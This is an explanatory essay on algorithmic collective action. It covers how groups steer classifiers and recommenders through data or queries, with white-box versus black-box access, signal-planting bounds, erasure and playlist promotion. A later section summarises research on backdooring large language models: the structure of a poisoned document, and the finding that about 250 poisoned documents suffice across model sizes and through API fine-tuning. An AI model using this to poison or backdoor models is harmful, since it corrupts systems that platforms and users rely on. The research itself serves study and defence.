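# How access to a model's internals or only its outputs shapes what a coordinated group can do to it

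## What kinds of access can a group have, and by which routes can it act?

Algorithmic collective action is a coordinated effort by a group of people to change what a machine-learning model does through the data or inputs they supply to it. The group, called a collective whatever its aim, might be freelancers who want a hiring platform to rank them higher, fans who want a streaming service to recommend an obscure singer, or fraudsters. The organisation that trains and runs the model is called the platform. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) began the formal study of the subject and describes practices that were already common. For instance, some social media users share screenshots of harmful posts instead of the posts themselves, so that the ranking algorithm does not rank the originals higher.

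Many of the techniques come from adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks on models. Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", because people who share data and coordinate are pursuing their interests legitimately. But the mathematics overlaps, and so does the practical problem of how much a group must know about a model to influence it. Some platforms publish their models, some only let people query them, and some reveal nothing. A group can also act before or after the model is trained.

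### How a résumé classifier learns and answers

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, a freelancing platform might use one to sort résumés by job role, such as database administrator or web developer. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier that sorts résumés into ten jobs. It is trained on 20,000 résumés and tested on another 5,000.

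The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into numbers. It combines these with its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers, to score each role. Its answer is the role with the highest score.

Training is the search for good parameters. The platform feeds in résumés whose correct role, the label, it already has. A loss function measures how far the model's scores are from the correct answers. The gradient of the loss then gives, for every parameter, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The platform moves all the parameters, θ for short, a small step the other way:

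θ_new = θ_old − η · g(θ_old)

Here g is the gradient averaged over the training data and η is the step size. After many steps the loss levels off, and the platform freezes θ and deploys the model. The deployed model scores résumés, but no résumé changes θ until the platform trains again.

Gradients also work in the other direction. Hold θ fixed, vary the résumé, and the gradient of a score shows which changes to the input would raise it. (Text makes this harder than images do, since nobody can add a hundredth of a word.)

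A group can therefore take one of two routes. On the training route, it changes the data the model learns from, which changes θ. On the deployment route, it leaves θ unchanged and chooses inputs to the finished model to get the answers it wants.

### What a group can see

A group with white-box access can see the model's architecture and parameters, which is enough to compute gradients. A group with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters, or having part of the training data. A group with no access can neither inspect the model nor query it at will.

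A toy version of the classifier, which only adds up points for words, illustrates how useful each level of access is. An applicant's résumé scores 3.1 for web developer and 2.8 for database administrator, but she wants the database administrator label. Each mention of "backup" adds 0.5 to the administrator score, each mention of "index" adds 0.2, and neither word affects the web developer score.

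- With white-box access she reads 0.5 and 0.2 straight off the parameters. One "backup" or two mentions of "index" will do, and she knows it without submitting anything.
- With black-box access and full scores she submits the résumé twice, once with "backup" added. The score rises from 2.8 to 3.3, and the difference is the parameter. She pays one extra query per word.
- With black-box access and a bare label she sees the answer flip when she adds "backup". When she adds one "index", nothing happens, and the word looks useless until she tries it a second time. She can work out that "backup" is the stronger word, but not by how much.
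- With only later consequences to go on, she sends off the résumé and three weeks afterwards a rejection arrives. The cause may have been the label, her rates or a recruiter in a hurry, and she has no second application to compare it with.

Real networks are harder to probe because the effect of a word depends on the words around it, so a difference measured on one résumé may not hold on the next. The language model that Hardt and colleagues used has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, too many for most applicants to try one by one.

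The usual reference for these distinctions is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 100-2). It separates score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence scores, from decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. It has no separate class for delayed consequences such as the rejection, and these hardly count as black-box access if the applicant cannot try again whenever she likes.

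Their boundaries also differ slightly. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box attackers as having full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the settings that the platform chose before training. Their black-box attackers have little or no knowledge and only "might" be able to query the model. A freelancer who can test fifty drafts and one who can test none would both count as black-box. These positions are very different for a group planning what to do, so having no access should be a separate category.

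### What a group can change

Knowing about a model is different from being able to act on it. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacker knowledge on one dimension and six attacker capabilities on another.

Freelancers have two of the six capabilities. They write their own résumés, so they control part of the training data (if the platform trains on them) and part of what the finished model later reads, which the taxonomy calls testing data control. They may also have query access, though this is an odd item in a list of capabilities because it provides knowledge. The taxonomy's "label limit" is really a restriction. It describes whether contributors can set the labels on their data as well as the content. For example, a freelancer may pick her own job category or a recruiter may assign it, depending on the platform. The platform normally keeps the last two capabilities, control over the parameters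 and over the source code. One exception is federated learning, in which many participants train a model jointly and send in updates to the model itself.

Other authors draw these lines differently, which affects how one reads their results. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on defences against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and later activates with a chosen pattern. It places attackers on a single scale of "access and control". One grey-box example is an attacker who can slip samples into part of the training data but controls neither the model nor the training. One black-box example is an attacker who alters physical objects, such as stop signs, in the hope that pictures of them end up in the training data. Freelancers who edit their résumés and see nothing of the model fit both descriptions reasonably well. In NIST's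 terms, they unambiguously have black-box knowledge and control of some training data.

So a "black-box" result in one paper and a "white-box" result in another may differ in what the attackers could change as well as in what they could see. To isolate the effect of what attackers can see, a study has to compare attackers who can change the same things.

### Four cases

Combining the two main kinds of access with the two routes gives four situations. In each, the group consists of freelancers who want the platform to label them as database administrators.

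| | Training route | Deployment route |
|---|---|---|
| **White-box access** | The platform has published its classifier. Members compute which changes to their own résumés would pull the parameters furthest towards the label they want, and make them before the next round of training. | The platform has published its classifier. Members compute which changes of wording would move a particular résumé to the label they want, and the applicant sends that version. |
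| **Black-box access** | Members put the same rare character into their résumés for the role. Once the platform has retrained, they submit test résumés to see whether the character now brings the label. | Members submit variants of a résumé, compare the scores or labels that come back, and share the wording that worked. |

Each success on the deployment route affects the result for only one résumé. The training route changes the model itself, so applicants outside the group may also get different answers.

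To use the rare character, a group needs a little access by both routes. Members must put the character into the training data, and someone must later put it into a new résumé to benefit. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks, which work the same way, are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data.

Knowledge of a model's parameters also stays useful for longer on the deployment route than on the training route. At deployment, a group can inspect the same model that will answer it, whereas a group acting through training data inspects a model that the platform is about to replace. Hardt and colleagues analyse a strategy in which the collective sees the current model at every step of training and adjusts its data each time, and they note that such interaction is typical of federated learning. A platform that retrains privately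 twice a year doesn't allow this. Before looking at any experiments, one would therefore expect white-box access to be more useful on the deployment route.

### What a group has that one person lacks

A person acting alone has little influence through the training route. Because g is an average, one résumé in 20,000 carries 0.005% of the weight. Hardt and colleagues conclude that individuals in a large population are largely powerless to change the deployed model systematically, and are left with simple attacks or strategies that have no lasting effect on learning. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes the same point about music, where altering a single playlist does little but many listeners with a shared objective can make an underrepresented artist visible.

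A group's effect on training depends on its share of the data rather than its number of members. The average gradient is the same whether a thousand members each alter one résumé or one person uploads the same thousand résumés from fake accounts. The real group's advantage is that its thousand accounts are genuine, so it doesn't have to forge them and the platform has less reason to remove them.

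One person can use the deployment route alone, since a single well-chosen résumé can get the answer it was written for. A group can help find that résumé faster. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. If a platform allowed ten test résumés per account per day, one person might need a hundred days to submit 1,000, while a hundred members could submit them in one day. The group would actually save less time than this, because such methods often choose each query based on earlier answers, so members would have to wait for one another.

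A group's control is roughly the sum of what its members contribute, but it can be enough for one member to have the knowledge the group needs. Karan and colleagues describe a hypothetical collective in which only some members have access to the underlying model. If they share what they find, everyone can act on it. Similarly, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* reports that web scraping can supply the public information a group needs to set up its strategy on playlists, and one competent volunteer can do the scraping for everyone. Members can also combine their own data to estimate what the rest of the platform's data looks like, which a single user can hardly do.

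Acting as a group has drawbacks. If a thousand people know the plan, the platform is likely to find out, and members may misunderstand the plan or not bother to carry it out.

### The claim that access decides the tactics

Karan and colleagues' framework for comparing collectives has six components, including access to the model, the actions available to members, and the group's means of measuring success. They write that a collective with white-box access, or one facing a public model, "can construct a highly specific adversarial attack", while one with no access to the model and no awareness of it may have to fall back on "more unsophisticated tactics".

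This is plausible, but they do not test it. In their résumé experiments, both collectives insert characters into text and change labels, and neither has more access to the model than the other. In their experiments with a film recommender, no user has direct access to the model, and members can only add or change ratings. Access never varies within an experiment, so the results cannot show what a group would gain from having more of it.

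The claim is also limited to the form of the tactics and leaves open how well they work. Crude tactics can succeed. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation. This left the detector unsure, though it would not necessarily have got past the human analysts reviewing such cases. Nothing in the account suggests that these attackers worked as a group, so it supports only the general point about crude tactics.

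Karan and colleagues' comparison also omits groups that cannot see the parameters but can query the model as often as they like. In the toy classifier, a group could recover the parameters from full scores with one query per word, so a black-box group's attack might be as specific as a white-box group's. A fair test would keep the route the same, change only what the group can see, and compare either how often a group of fixed size succeeds or how small a group can be and still succeed. For the training route, there is some reason to expect a modest difference, because the guarantee that Hardt and colleagues prove for a group planting a rare signal holds even if the group cannot see the parameters.

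## What can a group achieve through training data when it cannot see the model?

Freelancers can put the same rare symbol into their résumés so that the platform's model associates it with the label "database administrator". Hardt and colleagues call this signal planting. They prove that it works against an idealised platform, as long as the signal is rare in everyone else's data, and they test it on real résumés.

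### The mixture and the measure of success

Let α be the share of contributors who belong to the collective. Each contributor supplies one data point (x, y), where x is a résumé and y its label. If the group did nothing, these pairs would follow the base distribution P0. Members change their own pairs according to the common strategy, and the changed pairs follow a different distribution, P*. The platform trains on the mixture of the two:

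P = αP* + (1 − α)P0

In signal planting, each member replaces (x, y) with (g(x), y*), where g(x) is résumé x with the symbol added and y* is the target label. The group's success, S(α), is the probability that the trained classifier gives y* to g(x) when x is a random résumé from the base distribution. If S(α) = 0.9, adding the symbol gets the target label for nine résumés in ten. The critical mass for a given level of success is the smallest α at which some strategy reaches that level.

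This measures only labels. *Performative Prediction* (2023) restates the result and notes that it does not cover outcomes such as monetary rewards. For example, recruiters won't hire more database administrators just because more résumés carry that label.

The difficulty of the task depends on the signal's rarity, ξ, and the target label's disadvantage, Δ. The rarity is the probability that a résumé from the base distribution already contains the signal. The disadvantage is the largest gap, across outsiders' résumés that contain the signal, between the probability of the most likely label and the probability of the target label, y*. It is 0 if y* is already the most likely label for every such résumé, and it can never exceed 1. A group that doesn't know Δ can therefore assume it is 1 when planning.

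### Deriving the guarantee

The theorem assumes that the platform knows P exactly, as if it had unlimited data. It also assumes that the platform's classifier is optimal, so it gives each possible résumé the label that appears most often with that exact résumé in P.

Take one particular résumé x that contains the symbol. Members contribute αP*(x) of the data in this form, always with the label y*. Outsiders contribute (1 − α)P0(x), with a variety of labels, and among them some rival label may lead y* by a margin Δx. The classifier picks y* if the members' contribution is larger than that lead:

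αP*(x) > (1 − α) · Δx · P0(x)

Divide the right-hand side by the left and call the result q(x):

q(x) = ((1 − α)/α) · Δx · P0(x)/P*(x)

The classifier picks y* whenever q(x) is below 1. Adding the symbol to a random résumé gives a random draw from P*, so S(α) is at least the probability, under P*, that q(x) is below 1. Now score each résumé 1 if q(x) is below 1 and 0 otherwise. Since q(x) is never negative, the score is always at least 1 − q(x), and so the average score is at least 1 minus the average of q(x). In that average P*(x) cancels, which leaves (1 − α)/α times the sum of Δx · P0(x) over all résumés with the symbol. No Δx is larger than Δ, and the P0(x) add up to at most ξ. Hence

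S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · ξ

Suppose a platform has a million résumés, 1,000 of them from members (α = 0.1%), and one in 10,000 of the others already contains the symbol (ξ = 0.0001). In the worst case (Δ = 1), these outsiders' résumés, about 100 in total, all have the same wrong label, and each cancels one member's résumé. The group loses at most 100 of its 1,000 résumés, so the bound guarantees a success rate of at least about 90%. With 5,000 members (α = 0.5%), the same 100 résumés can cancel only 2% of the group's, and the guarantee rises to about 98%.

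The table gives the guarantee for other combinations, again with Δ = 1. "None" means the formula gives a negative value. A group may do better than its guarantee.

| Rarity of the signal (ξ) | α = 0.1% | α = 0.5% | α = 1% | α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 90% | 98% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 80% | 90% | 99.1% |
| 0.01 | none | none | 1% | 91% |

Solving the same inequality for α gives an upper limit on the critical mass for a target success S*:

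α* ≤ Δξ / (1 − S* + Δξ)

For 90% success, the required group size is about 0.1%, 1% and 9% in the three rows. A signal ten times as common requires a group almost ten times as large.

Hardt and colleagues also consider an altruistic group that wants a better outcome for people in a vulnerable subpopulation. The signal is then resemblance to someone in that subpopulation, which is much less rare than a symbol. If the subpopulation makes up 2% of users, the formula gives a collective size of about 17% to guarantee 90% success.

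### Why the parameters do not matter, and what does

The bound does not include θ or the architecture. The group tells its members which symbol and label to use, and the platform's training encodes the correlation between them in the model's parameters. The group would give the same instruction even if it had read every parameter of last year's model.

The group does need to know something about other people's data, because it has to pick a signal that few outsiders use. It also needs the signal to survive whatever the platform does to the text before training. The model in Hardt and colleagues' experiment is an "uncased" one, which converts capital letters to lower case, so a group that chose odd capitalisation as its signal would have planted nothing at all. (Some other goals require more. To make a classifier ignore a feature, members need statistics about the base distribution.)

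An optimal classifier is the easiest kind to steer because it makes full use of its data, including a regularity that appears in only 0.1% of it. A poorly trained classifier may fail to learn the regularity, in which case the members' changes to their résumés have no effect.

The effect of poor training on the guarantee is harder to determine than the 2023 text suggests. The text calls a classifier ε-optimal if it is optimal for some distribution within distance ε of P, where distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For such a classifier, the text subtracts ε/(1 − ε) from the guarantee, which is too little. If a platform somehow disregarded the members' data and deployed the best classifier for P0, that classifier would be ε-optimal with ε = α, because P0 is within distance α of P. At α = 0.5%, Δ = 1 and ξ = 0.0001, the formula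 would still guarantee about 97.5% success. But if, for every résumé with the symbol, another label is more common than y* among outsiders, this classifier never gives y* to any of those résumés, and actual success is zero.

The same definition does support a guarantee with a larger deduction, 2ε/α. The nearby distribution can understate the target label by up to ε and overstate its rivals by up to ε, and the group has only its share α to outweigh that total of 2ε. The guarantee is therefore useful only if ε is small relative to α. For a collective of 0.5%, an ε of 0.025% lowers the guarantee by ten percentage points. This is a worst case, in which all of the classifier's errors fall on résumés with the symbol, and there is no reason to expect ordinary networks to fail this way. Still, the theorem gives little assurance about the networks that platforms actually train, so experiments are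 needed.

### When members cannot change their labels

Hardt and colleagues analyse a weaker strategy for platforms where members control only the text of their résumés. Members whose label is already y* add the symbol, and the others change nothing.

The guarantee now depends on a further quantity, p, the smallest probability that the base distribution gives to y* for any résumé. Against an optimal classifier,

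S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − p)/(pα)) · ξ

The quantity p is needed because the symbol has to work on every kind of résumé. If nobody with a graphic designer's résumé has the database administrator label, no member can supply an example that combines such a résumé with the symbol and that label. Examples from actual database administrators do not help with the designers' résumés, because an optimal classifier judges each résumé separately.

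A group that can't change labels can need far more contributors than one that can. With ξ = 0.0001, a group that can change labels needs at most about 0.1% of contributors for 90% success. A group that can't needs about 0.8% if p is 0.11, and about 10% if p is 0.01. At p = 0.001, the formula gives nearly 100%. Hardt and colleagues suggest leaving out the few résumés for which y* is least likely, which raises p for the rest but slightly lowers the guarantee.

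### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested whether any of this carries over to a real network, using 29,783 résumés from a large freelancing platform, 25,000 for training and the rest for testing. The task was to tag each résumé with up to ten IT skills. They started with DistilBERT, a compact language model that had already learned general patterns of English, and trained it further on the résumés for five epochs, or passes through the training data. By then, 93.8% of the tags it assigned were correct (its precision), and it found 88.9% of the correct tags (its recall).

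In each of more than 2,000 training runs, a random fraction of the training résumés belonged to the collective. As their signal, members inserted a small dash every 20 words, a formatting symbol that no other résumé contained. The researchers then put the dash into all the test résumés and counted how often the model included the target label among its tags and how often it ranked that label first.

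When members changed both the text and the label of well under 0.5% of the résumés (fewer than 125), the model consistently associated the signal with the target label. This held for both measures and for all three target labels (database administrator, web developer and software developer).

When members changed only the text, the collective needed around 10% of the résumés in the target class. That is roughly 275 résumés for database administrators, who made up 11% of the data, and about 1,250 for software developers, who made up half. Even then, the target label reliably appeared among the tags but did not reliably come first, so a platform that shows only the top category could still list a freelancer under her old one.

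Hardt and colleagues suspected that a small p was the cause. They tested this by giving random labels to a fraction of the training résumés, so that résumés of every kind sometimes carried the target label. Randomizing even a small fraction greatly increased how often the target came first. This supports their explanation, but a group could not do the same on a platform where it cannot change labels.

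Other variations were also consistent with the theory. Training for fewer epochs made both strategies less successful. Spacing the dashes anywhere from 10 to 50 words apart made little difference, since the dash was unique in every case.

The theory is less useful for predicting how many résumés the group needs. If no outsider uses the dash, ξ is zero, and even a single member would be certain to succeed against an optimal classifier. The real model needed dozens of résumés. Competition from outsiders cannot explain that number, so it must reflect how many examples this network needed to learn the association.

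The experiment's conditions also favored the collective, because its members were a random sample of all freelancers, as the theory assumes. A real group might consist mostly of web developers who know each other from a forum. Their examples would connect the dash with the target label on web developers' résumés, but the model might not extend this connection to an accountant's résumé.

### Whether anyone would join

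A critical mass of 125 people sounds easy to reach, but each of them needs a reason to take part. Hardt and colleagues adapt a classic model of collective action from economics. Joining costs a member c, for instance in time or fees, and gives her a benefit equal to the group's success, S(α). Someone who stays out still gets a fraction γ of that benefit. Joining is worthwhile if S(α) − c > γS(α), which is the same as

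S(α) > c/(1 − γ)

Suppose c is 0.1 and outsiders get half the benefit (γ = 0.5). People will want to join once the group's success rate passes 20%, and the group then sustains itself. If outsiders get 95% of the benefit, the threshold rises to 200%, which is impossible to reach. γ could well be that high for a planted symbol, because any freelancer who hears about the dash can use it without having contributed a training example. Keeping the symbol secret lowers γ but makes recruiting harder.

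### The same idea in large language models

A group can plant a signal in a language model in much the same way, even though the model has no fixed list of labels, by writing documents in which a rare phrase always precedes a certain kind of text. This is called a backdoor, and the rare phrase is its trigger. Earlier work measured the attacker's power as a percentage of the training data, and one experiment by Zhang and colleagues used 0.1%. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

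The true requirement may be far smaller, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which held the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their training data grew. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computing power, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. With three repetitions of every combination, this came to 72 models.

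Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with the trigger and ended in gibberish. The goal was a model that wrote gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of the model's output with and without the trigger. They considered the attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

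The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at a similar stage of training, after processing about the same number of poisoned documents.

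None of this required access to the parameters, because the documents were fixed before training began. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned two finished models, training them a little more on a small dataset. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose parameters are public, and GPT-3.5-turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. In both, the attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples. For the Llama model, this held even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The simple strategy therefore also works on a closed model. The researchers did not use the Llama parameters to design better examples, so the experiment does not show how much that would have helped.

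The pretraining tests covered only two simple behaviours, writing gibberish and switching from English to German. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviours would require more documents. They also did not check whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned documents had been spread out. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so it is an extrapolation to say that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for much larger models.

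Souly and colleagues also had a single attacker in mind. One determined person can write 250 web pages, so a group may be unnecessary for this kind of goal. A group matters more on platforms that accept only one résumé or profile per person.

### Does the share or the number decide?

The résumé experiment cannot show whether a group's influence depends on its share of the training data or its number of members. Hardt and colleagues trained on 25,000 résumés, of which 0.5% is 125. On a platform with a million résumés, a group would need 5,000 members if the share is what matters, but still only 125 if the number is.

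Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but their main comparison changes model size and the amount of clean text together. More clean text might dilute the poison, while larger models learn from fewer examples, which might make up for the dilution. Two other experiments help separate these effects. One doubled or halved the training text for a model of the same size, and the other increased the clean data in fine-tuning a hundredfold. The attack's success rate barely changed in either case, so dilution by itself seems to matter little.

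This is possible because the effects of occasional poisoned documents can accumulate over many training steps. The gradient at each step is an average, so a group's weight in it is only its share of the data, but clean text that never contains the trigger does little to undo what the model has learned about it. In a smaller experiment with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, Souly and colleagues found that packing more poisoned documents into the same step made each of them less effective. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, but leave this for further study.

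Hardt and colleagues' bound is compatible with a constant number of examples as long as the signal is unique (ξ = 0). The group's share then drops out of the formula for an optimal classifier, and the only remaining condition is that the model gets enough examples to learn from. They cite a theoretical result by Manoj and Blum that is also consistent with a constant number. In problems with two labels, a fixed number of points is enough for a backdoor if the model has enough capacity to memorise.

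*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) gives a guarantee for a finite group of n members among N people. Its error terms depend on n and N − n separately, so ten members among 10,000 people do not get the same guarantee as 1,000 among a million, even though both groups are 0.1% of the population.

The group's share of the training data matters again when outsiders also use the signal. Suppose the freelancers chose the word "backup" instead of the dash, and one résumé in 100 already contained it. On a platform with 25,000 résumés, about 250 from outsiders would contain the word, many with other labels. On a platform with a million, about 10,000 would. A group of 125 might have some effect on the smaller platform but would have very little chance on the larger one.

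## What can a group learn by pooling its own data, and what does it still miss?

A group that plants a signal gives every member the same symbol and the same label. Making a model ignore a feature takes more knowledge. Suppose older freelancers suspect that the platform's classifier uses graduation years to steer people who graduated before 1990 towards technical support. They want the classifier to give the same answer whatever the year. Hardt and colleagues studied this goal, called signal erasure, alongside planting. Members can't achieve it by all submitting the same label, because the label each should submit depends on the rest of her résumé.

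### Erasing a feature

Let g(x) be résumé x with the feature neutralised, for example with the graduation year changed to 2005. The group's success is the probability that the trained classifier gives x and g(x) the same label. Members change only the labels on their résumés, each to the most common label for g(x) in the base distribution. Suppose a woman who graduated in 1985 works in technical support, but most people with her résumé and the year 2005 are database administrators. She submits her true résumé with the label "database administrator". Once enough members do this, an optimal classifier gives that label to both versions, so the year no longer affects its prediction.

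A member can't work out the right label from her own résumé, because it depends on other people's résumés, but members can estimate it by pooling their records. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, by Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, gives conditions under which the estimate is reliable. For every neutralised résumé, one label must lead all the others by at least some margin η, measured as a share of the whole population. Neutralising a résumé twice must also have the same effect as doing it once. Setting the year to 2005 meets this second condition, but blending a faint pattern into a photo doesn't, because a second application makes the pattern stronger.

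The theorem then requires at least 2 ln(1/δ′)/η² members in the group, where δ′ is the permitted chance of error divided by roughly the number of quantities the group must estimate. It also requires at least as many outsiders. For example, with 100 possible résumés, ten neutralised versions and four labels, a group that wants 95% confidence needs about 8,000 members if the narrowest lead is 5% of the population, and about 199,000 if it is 1%. A smaller group may still guess the labels correctly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

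Even if erasure succeeds completely, the classifier could still answer "technical support" for the freelancers, because success means only that it gives the same answer with and without the original year. Gauthier and colleagues also note that erasure removes a feature's influence only if the feature is independent of the others. Someone who graduated in 1985 probably also lists older software, which the classifier can still use.

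### How accurate the pooled estimates are

Members' records are a random sample of the base distribution as long as the members are typical of everyone else. Gauthier and colleagues measure the sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. If n members estimate a proportion from their own records, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate exceeds the true value by no more than

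R(n) = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

At δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so R is about 0.039 for a group of 1,000 and 0.0039 for a group of 100,000. If 30% of the members in each group are database administrators, the smaller group can be 95% confident that the true share is above about 26%, and the larger group can be 95% confident that it is above about 29.6%.

An error of four percentage points makes it hard to learn about anything rare. If 1,000 members find a word in 1% of their résumés, they can conclude from the formula only that its true frequency is probably below 5%. Other inequalities are more precise for rare events, and Gauthier and colleagues suggest Bernstein's as a possible replacement.

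### Estimating the chances before acting

Planting requires no estimates, but members may want to know their chances before they alter anything, since altering data can expose them to risk. The guarantee in the previous section depends on quantities that a group can't observe, such as how many outsiders already use the signal. Gauthier and colleagues replace these with estimates from the members' own unaltered records and subtract enough to cover the sampling error. Against an optimal classifier, the group can count on winning a particular altered record if

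(n/N) · (p − 2R(n)) − ((N − n)/N) · (D + 2R(n) + 2R(N − n)) > 0

Here n is the number of members, N is the number of contributors, and p is the share of the members' altered records that look exactly like this one. D is the lead of the strongest rival label for this record, as a share of all records. The group estimates D from its own original data.

In the simplest case, all the altered records look the same (p = 1) and there are four labels. The group has to make several estimates at once, so for 95% overall confidence each can have only a 0.05/12 chance of being wrong, which makes R larger than before. A group of 1,000 on a platform of 20,000 supplies 5% of the data, but its error terms add up to about 13%, so it has no guarantee of success even if no outsider opposes it. A group of 100,000 on a platform of two million also supplies 5%, but it has more data to estimate from, so its error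 terms add up to only 1.3%, and it can count on almost complete success as long as D is below about 3.9%.

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that platforms with many users are more exposed to collectives, but this needs qualifying for planting. They compared platforms of 500,000, one million and two million people, and the guarantee improved with size. Both groups in the example above would submit the same records, so the larger one would be more certain of its influence but would not necessarily have more. For erasure, however, better estimates change what members submit. The larger group also has to recruit a hundred times as many people.

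### Success in steps

An optimal classifier labels each possible record separately, so a group can get the label it wants on some records while still too small to get it on others. Gauthier and colleagues describe each record as having its own resistance, which depends on how often the record occurs in the members' altered data and how strongly outsiders' data support another label.

In the experiments, a group wants a car-rating platform to label certain SUVs "Poor". Members' altered records all describe the same kind of SUV and differ only in country of manufacture. The table works through an invented case with three countries and unlimited data, so there is no sampling error.

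| Country of manufacture | Share of members' altered records | Lead of the strongest rival label, as a share of outsiders' records | Group size needed to win | Total success from there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1% | 2.0% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 2% | 6.3% | 80% |
| C | 20% | 3% | 13.0% | 100% |

This group gains nothing by growing from 3% to 6% of contributors, but it gains 30 percentage points by growing from 6% to 7%. Hardt and colleagues' formula produces a smooth curve instead, because it applies the highest resistance to every record. An organiser who relied on it might give up at 6%, just before the next jump.

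The experiments used a synthetic dataset and a platform of one million people. According to the guarantee, the group needed about 10% of contributors for a significant effect, but slightly less than 5% was enough in practice. The guarantee was also too cautious when the target label was "Excellent". That label was already the most common for all the relevant records, so success was 100% even if the group did nothing, but the guarantee still didn't cover small groups.

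Members might also want to stop the model from predicting a certain label, without caring what replaces it. Gauthier and colleagues call this unplanting. The group can plant one other label everywhere, but it does better to choose, for each altered record, the label that is already the strongest competitor, since that label needs the least added support to win. Part of the group supplies the data for choosing these labels, and the rest supplies the data for computing a guarantee of success. If the first part is too small, the choices are erratic, and if it is too large, the guarantee weakens. In the experiments, 2,000 members worked well for the first part. The tailored labels always gave a better guarantee than a single label, although planting "Good" everywhere came close because "Good" was the runner-up for most of the records. In practice, about 3% of contributors was enough, while the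 guarantee required 10%.

These methods suit data with a limited number of possible records, such as responses to a form with a few drop-down menus. Gauthier and colleagues assume a finite set of possible records and divide the permitted chance of error among them. Free-text résumés vary so much that hardly any two freelancers in a group would have the same one, so the group would first need to summarise each résumé using a few categories.

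### When members cannot change their labels

Pooling also suggests a better plan for groups on platforms that assign the labels themselves. In the version Hardt and colleagues analysed, members who already have the target label add the signal and the others do nothing. Gauthier and colleagues also have the others make sure their records don't contain the signal.

Deleting the signal from some members' résumés helps if the signal is an ordinary word such as "backup", but changes nothing if it is a dash that nobody else uses. Database administrators in the group add "backup" and web developers in the group delete it, so among members, only database administrators' résumés contain the word. The benefit is small for a small group. If its members are typical of the population, a group of 1% can remove only about 1% of the competing examples. The web developers also have to leave a true and possibly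 useful word off their résumés.

### Promoting a song

Music recommendation offers a test of how much a group loses when its statistics are poor. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) studies fans who want a streaming service to recommend a new song. The study used a public version of the model Deezer uses to extend playlists, trained on one million playlists created by Spotify users. Each member of the collective adds the song once to one playlist and changes nothing else, so the only decision is where to put it.

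The position matters because the model learns which songs tend to follow a given sequence, and it recommends only the few with the highest scores. A song that scores just below those few for a thousand listeners is recommended to none of them. Fans therefore do better to concentrate on sequences where they can raise the song's score enough for the model to recommend it.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner propose two ways to do this:

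- Members place the song directly after the rarest song in their playlist. If that song occurs in only three playlists on the platform, a single insertion accounts for a third of what follows it. Members need to know how popular each song is across the whole platform.
- Members place the song directly before a song that is popular among the group's own playlists. The sequences that lead up to a popular song look similar to the model, so the members' insertions reinforce one another. Members need only count the songs in their pooled playlists.

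The researchers measured amplification, the share of listeners who are recommended the new song divided by the share of playlists the group altered. A value of 1 means influence is proportional to effort. With complete song statistics, the rare-song strategy reached an amplification of up to 25 for a group with about 250 playlists (0.025% of the total). The song received 40 times as many recommendations as an average song with the same number of occurrences. The absolute effect is still modest, at about 0.6% of listeners (25 times 0.025%).

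Putting the song at a random position achieved nothing for a group of 0.02% but produced an amplification of about 3.4 for a group of 0.1%. Putting it at the same position in every playlist was almost useless at every group size tested. The popular-song strategy began to work at about 0.1% and reached an amplification of 10 at 2%, which meant about a fifth of listeners got the recommendation.

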